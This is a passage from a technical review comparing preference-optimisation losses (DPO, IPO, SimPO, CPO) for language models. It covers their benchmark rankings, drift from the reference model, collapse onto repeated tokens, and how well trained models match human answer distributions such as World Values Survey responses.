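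The search also casts doubt on IPO's poor results in 2024. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on general chat data, the best τ for IPO was 0.001, a tenth of the smallest value that Meng and colleagues had tried. With this setting, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of the eight losses on Mistral, while SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 harder prompts. DPO's best values of β, 0.003 and 0.005, were also below the earlier search range.

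No setting was best everywhere. DPO did best with a β of 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B but with 0.1 on maths with Qwen 2.5 7B. Most losses came close to their full performance with 10% of the data for the preceding supervised fine-tuning, but with only 1 to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that both use a reference model.

Their own explanation for the remaining differences is that losses comparing the two responses in a pair do better than losses scoring each response separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four losses that compare responses beat all four that score them separately. If the grouping made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of this result. DPO, IPO and SimPO all compare responses, so the distinction gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

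### Why the rankings depend on the measure

CPO has some of the lowest win rates but often does well on maths. Xiao and colleagues tested all four losses on ten benchmarks with fixed answers, using the same four starting models as Meng and colleagues. (Their AlpacaEval results for the four losses match Meng and colleagues' to the decimal, so they do not count as a second test of the win rates.)

| GSM8K accuracy (%), Xiao and colleagues | DPO | IPO | SimPO | CPO |
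|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 21.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 38.7 | 22.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 35.3 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 49.8 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.4 |

CPO came first on three of the four models, but it also had the lowest length-controlled win rate of the four losses on three of the four models. The DPO and SimPO scores for Mistral instruct are less certain because they are identical on four of the ten benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

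The likelihood term may explain both results. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a falling probability for chosen responses hurts maths in particular, because those responses are often correct solutions. CPO's likelihood term counteracts this fall, but it also ties the model to the chosen responses in the dataset, which may not be good enough to win many comparisons. Two other experiments show that such a term can lower win rates. Pang and colleagues added one to DPO on Llama-3, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 9.4% to 4.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained ORPO with and without its likelihood term, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and measured win rates of 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it.

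CPO's advantage on maths varies between studies. When Pang and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 models on GSM8K, CPO again came first, followed by DPO and SimPO, but only 3 points separated them, compared with 15 in Xiao and colleagues' results. SimPO had the highest average of the three over six benchmarks and CPO the lowest, partly because SimPO did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Across Xiao and colleagues' ten benchmarks, IPO had the worst average rank of the four losses on every model, although it did well on GSM8K with both instruct models.

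The ranking of methods by win rate can also depend on the benchmark. On Mistral Instruct, Meng and colleagues found that CPO had a higher win rate than SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% versus 21.0%) but a lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% versus 32.1%). CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard did not adjust for length.

Preference accuracy can move in the opposite direction to win rate even when the loss function stays the same. Meng and colleagues measured preference accuracy with SimPO's own score and found that it kept rising as they increased γ, while the win rate first rose and then fell. Preference accuracy covers only the stored responses, so it does not fall when the model starts writing worse responses itself. SimPO had higher preference accuracy than DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests, but for the same reason this did not guarantee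 a higher win rate when Pang and colleagues changed the judge.

### What the scores leave out about probabilities

These comparisons contain almost no information about the models' probabilities, apart from measurements of drift from the reference model. Li's models always output the most probable next token, so their scores do not depend on how probable it was. Win rates do involve sampling, but often from altered probabilities. For AlpacaEval 2, Xiao and colleagues used temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable. At 0.5, a 70–30 split between two one-word answers becomes 84–16.

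The maths scores from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1 and averaged over many attempts, are the most informative in this respect because they estimate the average probability of a correct answer. But the DPO model's score of 50% on one test, MATH500, could come from a model that is uncertain about every problem and solves each one half the time, or from one that is uncertain about none, always solving half of the problems and never the rest.

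The training data in these studies do not measure human disagreement. Li's pairs come from maths problems with known answers, and the chat experiments with base models used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated the responses. Pang and colleagues found that the two ratings differ by less than 1 point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, but the four losses use only which response was rated higher. These pairs therefore give a model no human vote shares to reproduce, and none of the studies compared a model's probabilities with human vote shares.

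Choosing settings by accuracy may even reduce fidelity. The DPO setting with the best win rate on Llama 3.1 8B was β = 0.003. If people split 70–30 between two answers and the reference model gives both equal probability, DPO's optimum at that β is a log-odds gap of 282 nats, compared with 0.85 for the human split. A short training run stops far from that optimum, but a search based only on win rates does not favour settings with more faithful probabilities.

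## Measurements of drift from the starting model

Studies of drift compare the trained policy with the reference model. The reference model learned its grammar, factual knowledge and skills in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and preference pairs cover only a small part of these. A model whose probabilities have barely changed during preference training has probably kept these abilities, so researchers use a small divergence from the reference model as a proxy for retained behaviour.

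A policy can have a small divergence from the reference model and still disagree with people. Suppose 70% of people choose A and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.90. A policy that stays at 0.90 has no drift but is 0.15 nats from the human split. Moving it to 0.70 would match the human split exactly but add 0.15 nats of drift.

### Which responses the KL covers

RLHF penalises KL(π‖π_ref), the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from the policy. Some studies instead compare the policy with the reference model on stored chosen responses. The policy may almost never produce those responses, so this comparison can fail to show where the probability has gone. In the earlier example with the answers "No", "Never" and "Yes", Policy 2 had a KL(π‖π_ref) of 1.10 nats. Measuring only the chosen answer "No" would show that its log-probability fell by about 9 nats, but not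 that the probability had moved to "Yes".

Some studies also report total drift over a response, while others report the average per token. A drift of 0.4 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 100-token response, so the two measures cannot be compared without the response length.

### KL on the models' own samples

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, measured drift on the trained models' own responses. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length. They took the training pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the test prompts from HH-RLHF to imitate users whose questions differ from the training data. A separate reward model scored the responses.

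The experiments, which took about 86,000 GPU-hours, covered five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with several learning rates and either one or three passes over the data. At their best settings, the three losses had average scores within 0.05 points of each other. In direct comparisons, SimPO's best model beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%.

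| Best run of each loss | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model, whole response (nats) | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divided by average length (nats per token) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

SimPO's total KL was 21% lower than DPO's, but its responses were 23% shorter, so it drifted about as far per token. Only LN-DPO drifted less than DPO both in total and per token. These figures are approximate, because Ahrabian and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least probable tokens, which gives likely responses extra weight.

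The losses differed more in how much their performance fell with imperfect settings. DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and the run at the 75th percentile, while that of SimPO and LN-DPO dropped less. Among the top 10% of settings, DPO had the lowest KL, which Ahrabian and colleagues attribute to the many DPO runs that had failed to improve on the fine-tuned model. A low KL can therefore mean that training had little effect.

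Ahrabian and colleagues nevertheless recommend LN-DPO for some uses, because they think SimPO's lack of a reference model could let it diverge drastically and lose performance on other benchmarks. They did not test other benchmarks, and their best SimPO run did not diverge drastically compared with DPO.

### KL on stored chosen responses

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed modest without a KL penalty. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured KL on held-out chosen responses, most of which other models had written. Raising β lowered the KL for both SimPO and DPO, and at high values it lowered DPO's more.

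In the same experiment, smaller values of β gave higher win rates even though they also led to higher KL. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile. On the instruct version of Llama-3, a stronger starting model, they sometimes got better results with a β of 10.

In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) also measured KL on chosen responses, but on Mistral-7B Instruct. These responses were the best of five samples from the starting model, so the measurement comes closer to testing whether the policy could still write the starting model's responses.

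Wang and colleagues' method learns a threshold for each prompt and trains the model to score the chosen response above it and the rejected response below it. Adding the threshold to DPO and SimPO made the KL lower and steadier, especially early in training. Wang and colleagues call smooth KL essential for preserving the original behaviour, but they did not test that claim separately. With the threshold, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.5% to 23.1%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 13.4% to 11.1%. SimPO's win rates fell slightly on both benchmarks.

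### Quality at equal KL

Policies can also differ in quality after drifting equally far. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested this with trust-region versions of DPO and IPO, which update the reference model during training. The soft version moves the reference model's parameters partway towards the policy's after every step. The hard version copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps.

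A hard update resets h, the change relative to the reference model, to zero for every pair. In DPO, this restores the gradient to its initial strength on pairs the policy has already learned. Gorbatovski and colleagues hoped this would interrupt the tendency of both responses to lose probability together.

One study compared ordinary DPO and IPO with trust-region versions by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. It measured KL from the original fine-tuned model on the full test set, and used GPT-4 to score responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL, the ordinary and trust-region versions had similar scores. At higher KL, scores for ordinary DPO and IPO fell, while scores for the trust-region versions kept rising for longer. The differences were modest, with all average scores within about one point of each other.

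KL divergence from the starting model measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the change improved its responses. DPO with β = 0.01 and the trust-region version with β = 0.03 reached the same KL, but the trust-region policy produced better responses. It also gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that less probability had shifted to text outside the dataset, and that preventing that shift matters more than making rejected responses improbable.

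In the larger experiment on Llama-3-8B, the trust-region versions raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.2% to as much as 27.7% for DPO and from 14.4% to as much as 29.5% for IPO. This comparison did not hold KL equal, and the baselines were published results from Meng and colleagues, whose search may have missed IPO's best settings. The gains also depended on the update rate. When the soft version moved the reference model only 10% of the way at each step, the win rates were close to the baselines, at 17.2% for DPO and 15.1% for IPO.

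Updating the reference model also removes the fixed limit on IPO's margin, because the target of 1/(2τ) applies again after each update. On the 70–30 question, with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, ordinary IPO at τ = 0.1 stops at a gap of 2 nats, which gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.88. If training converges four times, with a hard update after each of the first three, the gap reaches 8 nats and the probability 0.9997. A model can therefore give better responses at equal KL and still fit a divided population much worse.

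### Adding a likelihood term to SimPO

If a falling probability for chosen responses is part of the problem, a term that supports this probability should help. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, tested this by comparing SimPO with a loss that they call CPO:

SimPO's loss − (λ/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x)

Unlike the original CPO, this version keeps SimPO's length normalisation and target margin γ. It also divides the likelihood term by the length of the chosen response. Comparing it with SimPO therefore isolates the effect of the likelihood term, which a comparison using the original CPO would not do.

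Training was repeated at four learning rates, and three quantities were tracked: the reward margin, the accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher reward), and the log-likelihood of the chosen response. With SimPO alone, the margin and accuracy rose while the chosen response's log-likelihood fell. At λ = 0.5, the likelihood term reduced this fall, but accuracy was lower than with SimPO alone. At λ = 1, accuracy dropped considerably.

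Chen, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. With a strong enough penalty, the chosen response's likelihood never fell during training, but preference accuracy was well below DPO's.

These results are direct evidence of a trade-off between preference accuracy and the likelihood of chosen responses. A likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses share parameters, which also causes likelihood displacement. The likelihood term in this test was also fairly weak. At λ = 1 and with β between 2.5 and 10, the range that Chen, Liu and colleagues searched, SimPO's preference term can be up to 2.5 to 10 times as strong as the likelihood term, depending on β. In the original CPO, at its usual settings, the preference term is at most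 a tenth as strong.

The test does not show that the likelihood term brings the whole distribution closer to the reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues did not measure KL on the models' own samples, and the term rewards raising the probability of chosen responses without limit, even above the probability the reference model gave them.

Lower preference accuracy did not always mean a lower win rate either. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Mistral-7B Instruct on pairs of their own responses, with labels from three sources: a reward model that scored each response separately, and two language models that compared responses two at a time. Another language model, Mixtral, judged the results.

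| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) by source of labels | Llama-3.1, SimPO | Llama-3.1, SimPO with likelihood term | Mistral, SimPO | Mistral, SimPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 65.2 | 55.7 | 49.9 | 28.8 |
| Comparisons by Llama-3.1 8B | 66.8 | 82.9 | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| Comparisons by Llama-3.1 70B | 85.3 | 79.7 | 61.1 | 48.6 |

Counting the Arena-Hard results, SimPO without the likelihood term won nine of the twelve comparisons. On Llama-3.1, however, the version with the term went from 10 points behind to 16 points ahead when only the source of the labels changed.

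Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried a compromise that penalises a fall in the chosen response's likelihood only beyond a set allowance. On Llama-3.1, SimPO with this penalty had a win rate of 85.9%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary SimPO. It gave the chosen responses an average log-probability per token of −2.03 instead of −2.47, so a typical token had a probability of 0.13 instead of 0.085. Part of SimPO's drift therefore brought no gain in win rate. On Mistral, the same change raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 4 points but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 8.

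*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) also keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, because they often contain correct grammar and sound partial reasoning. Its loss combines a likelihood term on the chosen response with a penalty on very low token probabilities in the rejected one. The paper reports better scores than DPO and SimPO on judged benchmarks, but these do not measure drift.

### Entropy and top-token probability as warning signs

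A small fall in the chosen response's likelihood may even be useful. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B and a 35B model with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response leads the rejected one by a set margin. They tried six settings for each loss and used a reward model to compare the models' responses with GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 433 prompts.

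The best models had neither the highest likelihood for chosen responses nor the largest gap between chosen and rejected ones. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. The win probability of both DPO and IPO could fall after about 1,000 steps while the gap kept widening, so IPO's finite target did not prevent the decline.

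On two sets of general-knowledge questions, models that assigned a higher likelihood to the chosen responses also answered more accurately. This is some of the most direct support for treating drift as a sign of lost abilities, although it concerns the likelihood of chosen responses, not KL divergence.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that training has gone too far. The first is that the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens stops rising and starts to fall. In the DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose at first, as the policy shifted probability from the tokens of chosen responses to plausible alternatives. Later it began to fall, often at about the same time as the win probability did. They attribute the fall to the tokens of chosen responses having become less probable than others in the top ten, which the policy had started to favour too strongly. Wording across different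 prompts kept becoming more varied, but it now included irrelevant and nonsensical tokens.

The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most probable tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy within the top ten kept rising while the top ten lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Sampling then picks unlikely tokens more often, which can cause errors such as switching language mid-response. Entropy within the top ten does not measure this shift, because it does not depend on how much probability the other tokens hold.

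Shi and colleagues also tested DPO with an added likelihood term, using three values of β and four weights for the term. The term had little effect on performance when it barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses, but when it had a larger effect, it could raise that likelihood too far.

### Collapse onto a single token

In the most extreme form of drift, the policy repeats the same token. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens while preference accuracy stays high. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank descriptions of driving decisions by the severity of their consequences. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the right response first 99.5% of the time, but almost every text it generated was the fragment "textt" repeated. In the same set-up, 14 of 17 base models collapsed within six times the original training length.

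They traced the collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the probability of each next token. The shift was nearly the same across positions, prompts, and chosen and rejected responses. In the collapsing runs they examined, it lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3. The loss depends only on the margin, so it hardly penalises such a shift. Likelihood displacement can start in the same way, but here the shift eventually makes one token more probable than any the base model would have written.

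Further experiments suggest that the shift helps cause the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on a collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate responses from 100% to zero.

Whether a run collapsed depended largely on the loss's demand, which Li and colleagues define as the margin per token at which the gradient has shrunk to about 1% of its initial strength. For a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, the demand is about 5/β nats per token. SimPO's γ adds γ/β to this. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so its demand is about 5/β divided by the number of tokens, which averaged 182 in the UltraFeedback pairs.

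The table gives results on UltraFeedback. The base training length is three passes over the study's own training pairs, which is about as much training as three quarters of a pass over the larger dataset in SimPO's official recipe. For rejected responses, the fourth column shows how much of the probability that training removed from other tokens went to a single token. The win rates are based on a reward model's judgements.

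| Loss and starting model | Training length | Demand (nats per token) | Share taken by one token | Degenerate samples | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token average, β = 0.12, Llama-2 base | 1× | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 base | 1× | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 base | 3× | 2.4 | 9% | 28% | 6% |
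| SimPO, Llama-2 base, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3 | 1× | 3.0 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3 | 3× | 3.0 | 2.7% | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, Llama-2 base | 1× | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, Llama-2 base | 3× | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO's low demand protects it, and that the demand is low because DPO sums over tokens at the usual β. By the same formula, the SimPO settings in the 20-loss comparison on GSM8K (β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5) have a demand of 55 nats per token, which is higher than in the run that collapsed here. This is another reason to attribute SimPO's last place in that comparison to its settings.

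Collapse also depended on training length. SimPO collapsed only in runs that started from a base model, trained all its parameters and lasted three times the base length. In the driving experiments that trained every parameter, when collapse began depended on the learning rate summed over all steps. Li and colleagues used two earlier runs to predict that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it had collapsed by step 250.

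SimPO can also damage a model without causing it to collapse. After the shorter run from the Llama-2 base model, fewer than 1% of samples were repetitive or almost empty, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the base model's responses higher on about 90% of prompts. The lack of prior fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, because DPO improved the same base model.

No SimPO run collapsed when training started from a fine-tuned model, which is how developers normally use the method. However, tripling the training length cut the win rate from 63% to 34%. The policy also drifted further from the starting model. The average negative log-probability that the starting model gave to each token of the policy's samples rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats, so the probability of a typical token fell from 0.26 to 0.02.

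A likelihood term gave only partial protection. In the driving experiments at three times the base length, a run with such a term produced degenerate text in only 2% of samples. But on rejected responses, which the model would rarely write itself, 71% of the probability that other tokens lost still went to a single token. Li and colleagues did not train IPO or the original CPO, so their results do not show how either loss behaves in long runs.

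Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models with higher preference accuracy on held-out pairs tended to have lower win rates over the base model, with a rank correlation of −0.78 under one reward model and −0.79 under another. Win rates tended to be higher when more probability remained on the base model's ten most likely tokens, a simple measure of drift, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.87. These runs include settings that led to collapse, so the correlations do not mean that higher preference accuracy lowers quality at ordinary settings. However, the drift measure revealed the damage in the worst runs, and preference accuracy did not.

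## Comparisons with human answer distributions

The ideal experiment on fidelity to human answers would train models from several families with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO on the same preference pairs, and report both accuracy and KL divergence from the human answer distribution. Searches of arXiv found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere.

Existing comparisons cover parts of this experiment. Meng et al. and Ahrabian et al. compared DPO with SimPO, but used the starting model as the target. Hu, Kong et al. tested DPO and IPO against known probabilities, but only on an artificial problem with three responses. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) evaluated DPO and variants including IPO and CPO on a range of tasks, but it came out a month before SimPO. The studies that use human answers as the target mostly train DPO alone or compare it with methods other than IPO, SimPO and CPO.

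Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, come closest to the ideal format, because they report both accuracy and a KL divergence from human data for two model families. They used two datasets in which the same four annotators judged pairs of sentences and explained each judgement. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each annotator's judgements and explanations, then continued with DPO, using that annotator's response as the chosen one and another annotator's response to the same item as the rejected one. The KL divergence compares features of writing style, such as sentence length and frequency of words like "might", in the generated and human explanations.

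| Model and task | Accuracy, fine-tuning only | Accuracy, with DPO | Style KL, fine-tuning only | Style KL, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, does one sentence follow from the other? | 63.8% | 62.7% | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, same task | 51.2% | 51.2% | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3 4B, how closely related are the sentences? | 45.0% | 45.5% | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, same task | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0.118 | 0.187 |

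DPO moved Qwen's style closer to the annotators' on both tasks and Llama's further away on both. Accuracy barely changed, as expected, because the two responses in each pair had the same label or nearly the same score. In all four cases, a classifier identified the intended annotator with more confidence after DPO. For Llama on the second task, this confidence rose from 0.963 to 0.985 while the style KL rose by more than half, so the intended annotator became easier to identify from the model's writing even though its style did not move closer to that person's. Part of the gain in confidence may come from checkpoint selection, for which Chen, Hong and colleagues used a similar classifier. The KL in this study measures style, so it is not evidence about the distribution of the models' answers.

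### Accuracy, spread and fit on the World Values Survey

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared models' predictions with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, with details such as age, country, religion, trust in others and position on two scales of cultural values. The model predicted that person's answer as a single number. Training used 100,000 answers to 15 questions, from respondents in 12 countries, and testing used 10,000 answers to six other questions.

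Accuracy here is the share of predictions that match the respondent's answer. Ziaei also calculated the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human ones for each question in each country, and a spread ratio, the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the human ones. The main results use greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable answer.

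| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after general supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| The same, after further DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| The same, after supervised fine-tuning on survey answers | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
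| The same, after DPO on survey answers | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

(Tulu 3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1.)

Training on survey answers raised accuracy by 8.2 points for Tulu and by about 14.5 for Qwen. It also narrowed the spread of answers in all three runs, and the most accurate model's answers had only half the standard deviation of people's. The Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's still fell in every run, so the models' answers moved closer to people's overall.

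A model can have a narrower spread of answers and still fit human answers better, because the Wasserstein distance also depends on where the answers lie on the scale. Suppose that on a four-point scale, half of people choose 3 and half choose 4. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 2 has a perfect spread ratio of 1 but a Wasserstein distance of 2. A model that always answers 3 has a spread ratio of 0 but a distance of only 0.5. Ziaei calls the loss of spread "consensus collapse", and notes that the term does not mean a worse fit overall.

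The base model and the most accurate model, which was fine-tuned, had nearly the same Wasserstein distance from the human answer distributions, 0.52 and 0.55, with wide and overlapping error ranges. The base model's answers varied too much, while the fine-tuned model's varied too little.

As a baseline for accuracy, always giving the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned Qwen models did no better than this. Giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2%, even though the answers to a question would not vary within a country.

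The best model's accuracy in a country did not indicate how well it represented that country. It was right more often in Nigeria (60.9%) than in the United States (53.1%), but its spread ratio was 0.11 in Nigeria and 0.73 in the United States. Ratios ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 in the five Western countries and from 0.11 to 0.60 in the other seven. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. That was right 79% of the time, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei suggests that DPO had reinforced the socially desirable answer. However, Qwen trained with DPO on the same kind of pairs had a spread ratio of 1.02 on this question, so the DPO loss cannot be the only cause.

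### How much of the lost spread comes from DPO

The same loss had opposite effects on spread depending on the data. In Tulu's general training, supervised fine-tuning halved the spread ratio, from 1.22 to 0.59, and the DPO stage that followed raised it slightly, to 0.64. DPO on survey answers then lowered it to 0.50. (The first of these steps also involves a change of prompt, because the base model cannot take a chat prompt.)

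Greedy decoding is another possible cause. If people who fit the same description split 70–30 between two answers, a greedy model gives the majority answer for all of them, even if its probabilities are accurate. Ziaei therefore repeated the test by sampling from the two DPO models at temperatures up to 1, the temperature at which samples follow the model's own probabilities. The Wasserstein distance hardly changed, and the spread ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 for Tulu and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen.

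At a temperature of 1, only 3.7% of Tulu's sampled answers differed from its greedy ones, so it gave its top answer a probability of about 96% on average. That answer matched the respondent's only 58% of the time. The two-answer calculation predicts this overconfidence for DPO at a small β. Ziaei used β = 0.05, at which a 70–30 split leads to an optimal log-probability gap of 17 nats if the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

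How the pairs are built also matters. The chosen response was the respondent's own answer, and the rejected one was a different answer that someone else had given to the same question. Suppose 50% of people answer A, 30% B and 20% C, the description of the respondent doesn't help predict the answer, and the rejected answer is drawn at random from people who answered differently. A is then the chosen answer in 58% of the pairs that contain A and B, although it has 62.5% of their combined votes. With a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, DPO at β = 1 would reproduce a two-answer split, but here it would end up at about 43%, 31% and 27%. At β = 0.05, A would get 99.9%.

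Ziaei attributes the loss of spread to the training objective, because DPO narrowed Qwen's answers more than supervised fine-tuning did. The evidence is weak. The spread ratio changed by −0.11 under DPO and −0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the supervised run used three times as many epochs and four times the learning rate. Ziaei also sampled only from the DPO models. Supervised fine-tuning on individual answers minimises log loss, which favours probabilities that match the human distribution, but greedy decoding doesn't show those probabilities. Sampling from the supervised model at a temperature of 1 would have been more informative, and also useful for understanding CPO, whose likelihood term is the same loss.

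A reward built from human vote shares does not necessarily preserve those shares. In another experiment, Ziaei trained Qwen with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Each answer's reward was its popularity among respondents in the same country. Accuracy rose to 47.5% and the Wasserstein distance fell to 0.84, but the spread ratio dropped to 0.21. A model maximises this reward by always giving the most popular answer, which would also maximise a win rate.

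Ziaei also tried to restore the lost spread by replacing 5% of Tulu's answers with answers from the original Qwen model. On a held-out part of the test set, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. For Nigeria, the ratio reached only 0.36. Much of the added spread is probably noise, because Qwen fitted the human answers worst of all the models in the study.

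### Whether SimPO changes opinions less than DPO

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained models with DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs and measured the opinions the models expressed. They also tested PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. Their test has 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral, and drift is the change in the share of each stance during training. The test has no human target, so a large drift could move a model closer to public opinion or further from it.

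Most of the pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contain two responses with similar stances. To get a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive response was always chosen and one in which it was always rejected. The table gives the change in the share of the chosen stance, averaged over the 11 topics, for models first fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

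| Model and chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

DPO strongly amplified the chosen stance, while SimPO had a much smaller effect. On abortion, DPO raised Llama's share of supportive responses by 84 points when support was the chosen stance, and its share of opposing responses by 90 points when opposition was. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its target margin γ, because they say the training signal fades quickly once the chosen response leads by that margin.

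SimPO's loss does not behave this way at the settings they used. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, its target is a lead of 0.25 nats per token for the preferred response. For two 100-token responses that start out equally probable, SimPO's gradient weight at that lead is still 80% of its initial value. The same lead amounts to 25 nats in total, at which DPO's gradient weight with β = 0.1 has dropped to 15% of its initial value. If fading gradients were limiting the drift, DPO should have drifted less than SimPO.

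The learning rate is a more likely explanation, because DPO's was 20 times as high. With optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far the parameters move at each step. It matters more here because the labels are unanimous, so neither loss has a finite optimum. Bhatia and colleagues took both sets of values from earlier work, but they would have needed to try the same range of learning rates for each loss to compare them fairly.

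They varied γ and found that it made little difference to the drift. They took this as a sign that SimPO's limited drift comes from its structure rather than its settings. But if the margin were limiting the drift, a larger margin should have allowed more of it.

In their UltraFeedback results, SimPO raised the share of supportive responses by 27 points on climate action and 18 on immigration, while DPO raised them by 1 and 2 points. This is further evidence that SimPO is not inherently restrained. The learning rate cannot explain the reversal, because SimPO's was lower. Stance may have changed as a side effect of other differences between the chosen and rejected responses, such as tone, which the two losses weight differently.

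The study reports identical drift figures for Llama and Qwen models first fine-tuned on another dataset, Alpaca, so at least one set must be wrong. If the figures are right for either model, PPO moved the share of opposing responses by an average of 36 points at the low learning rate, more than DPO did. In that case, a low learning rate does not guarantee a small drift with every method.

### Learning the labels without matching people

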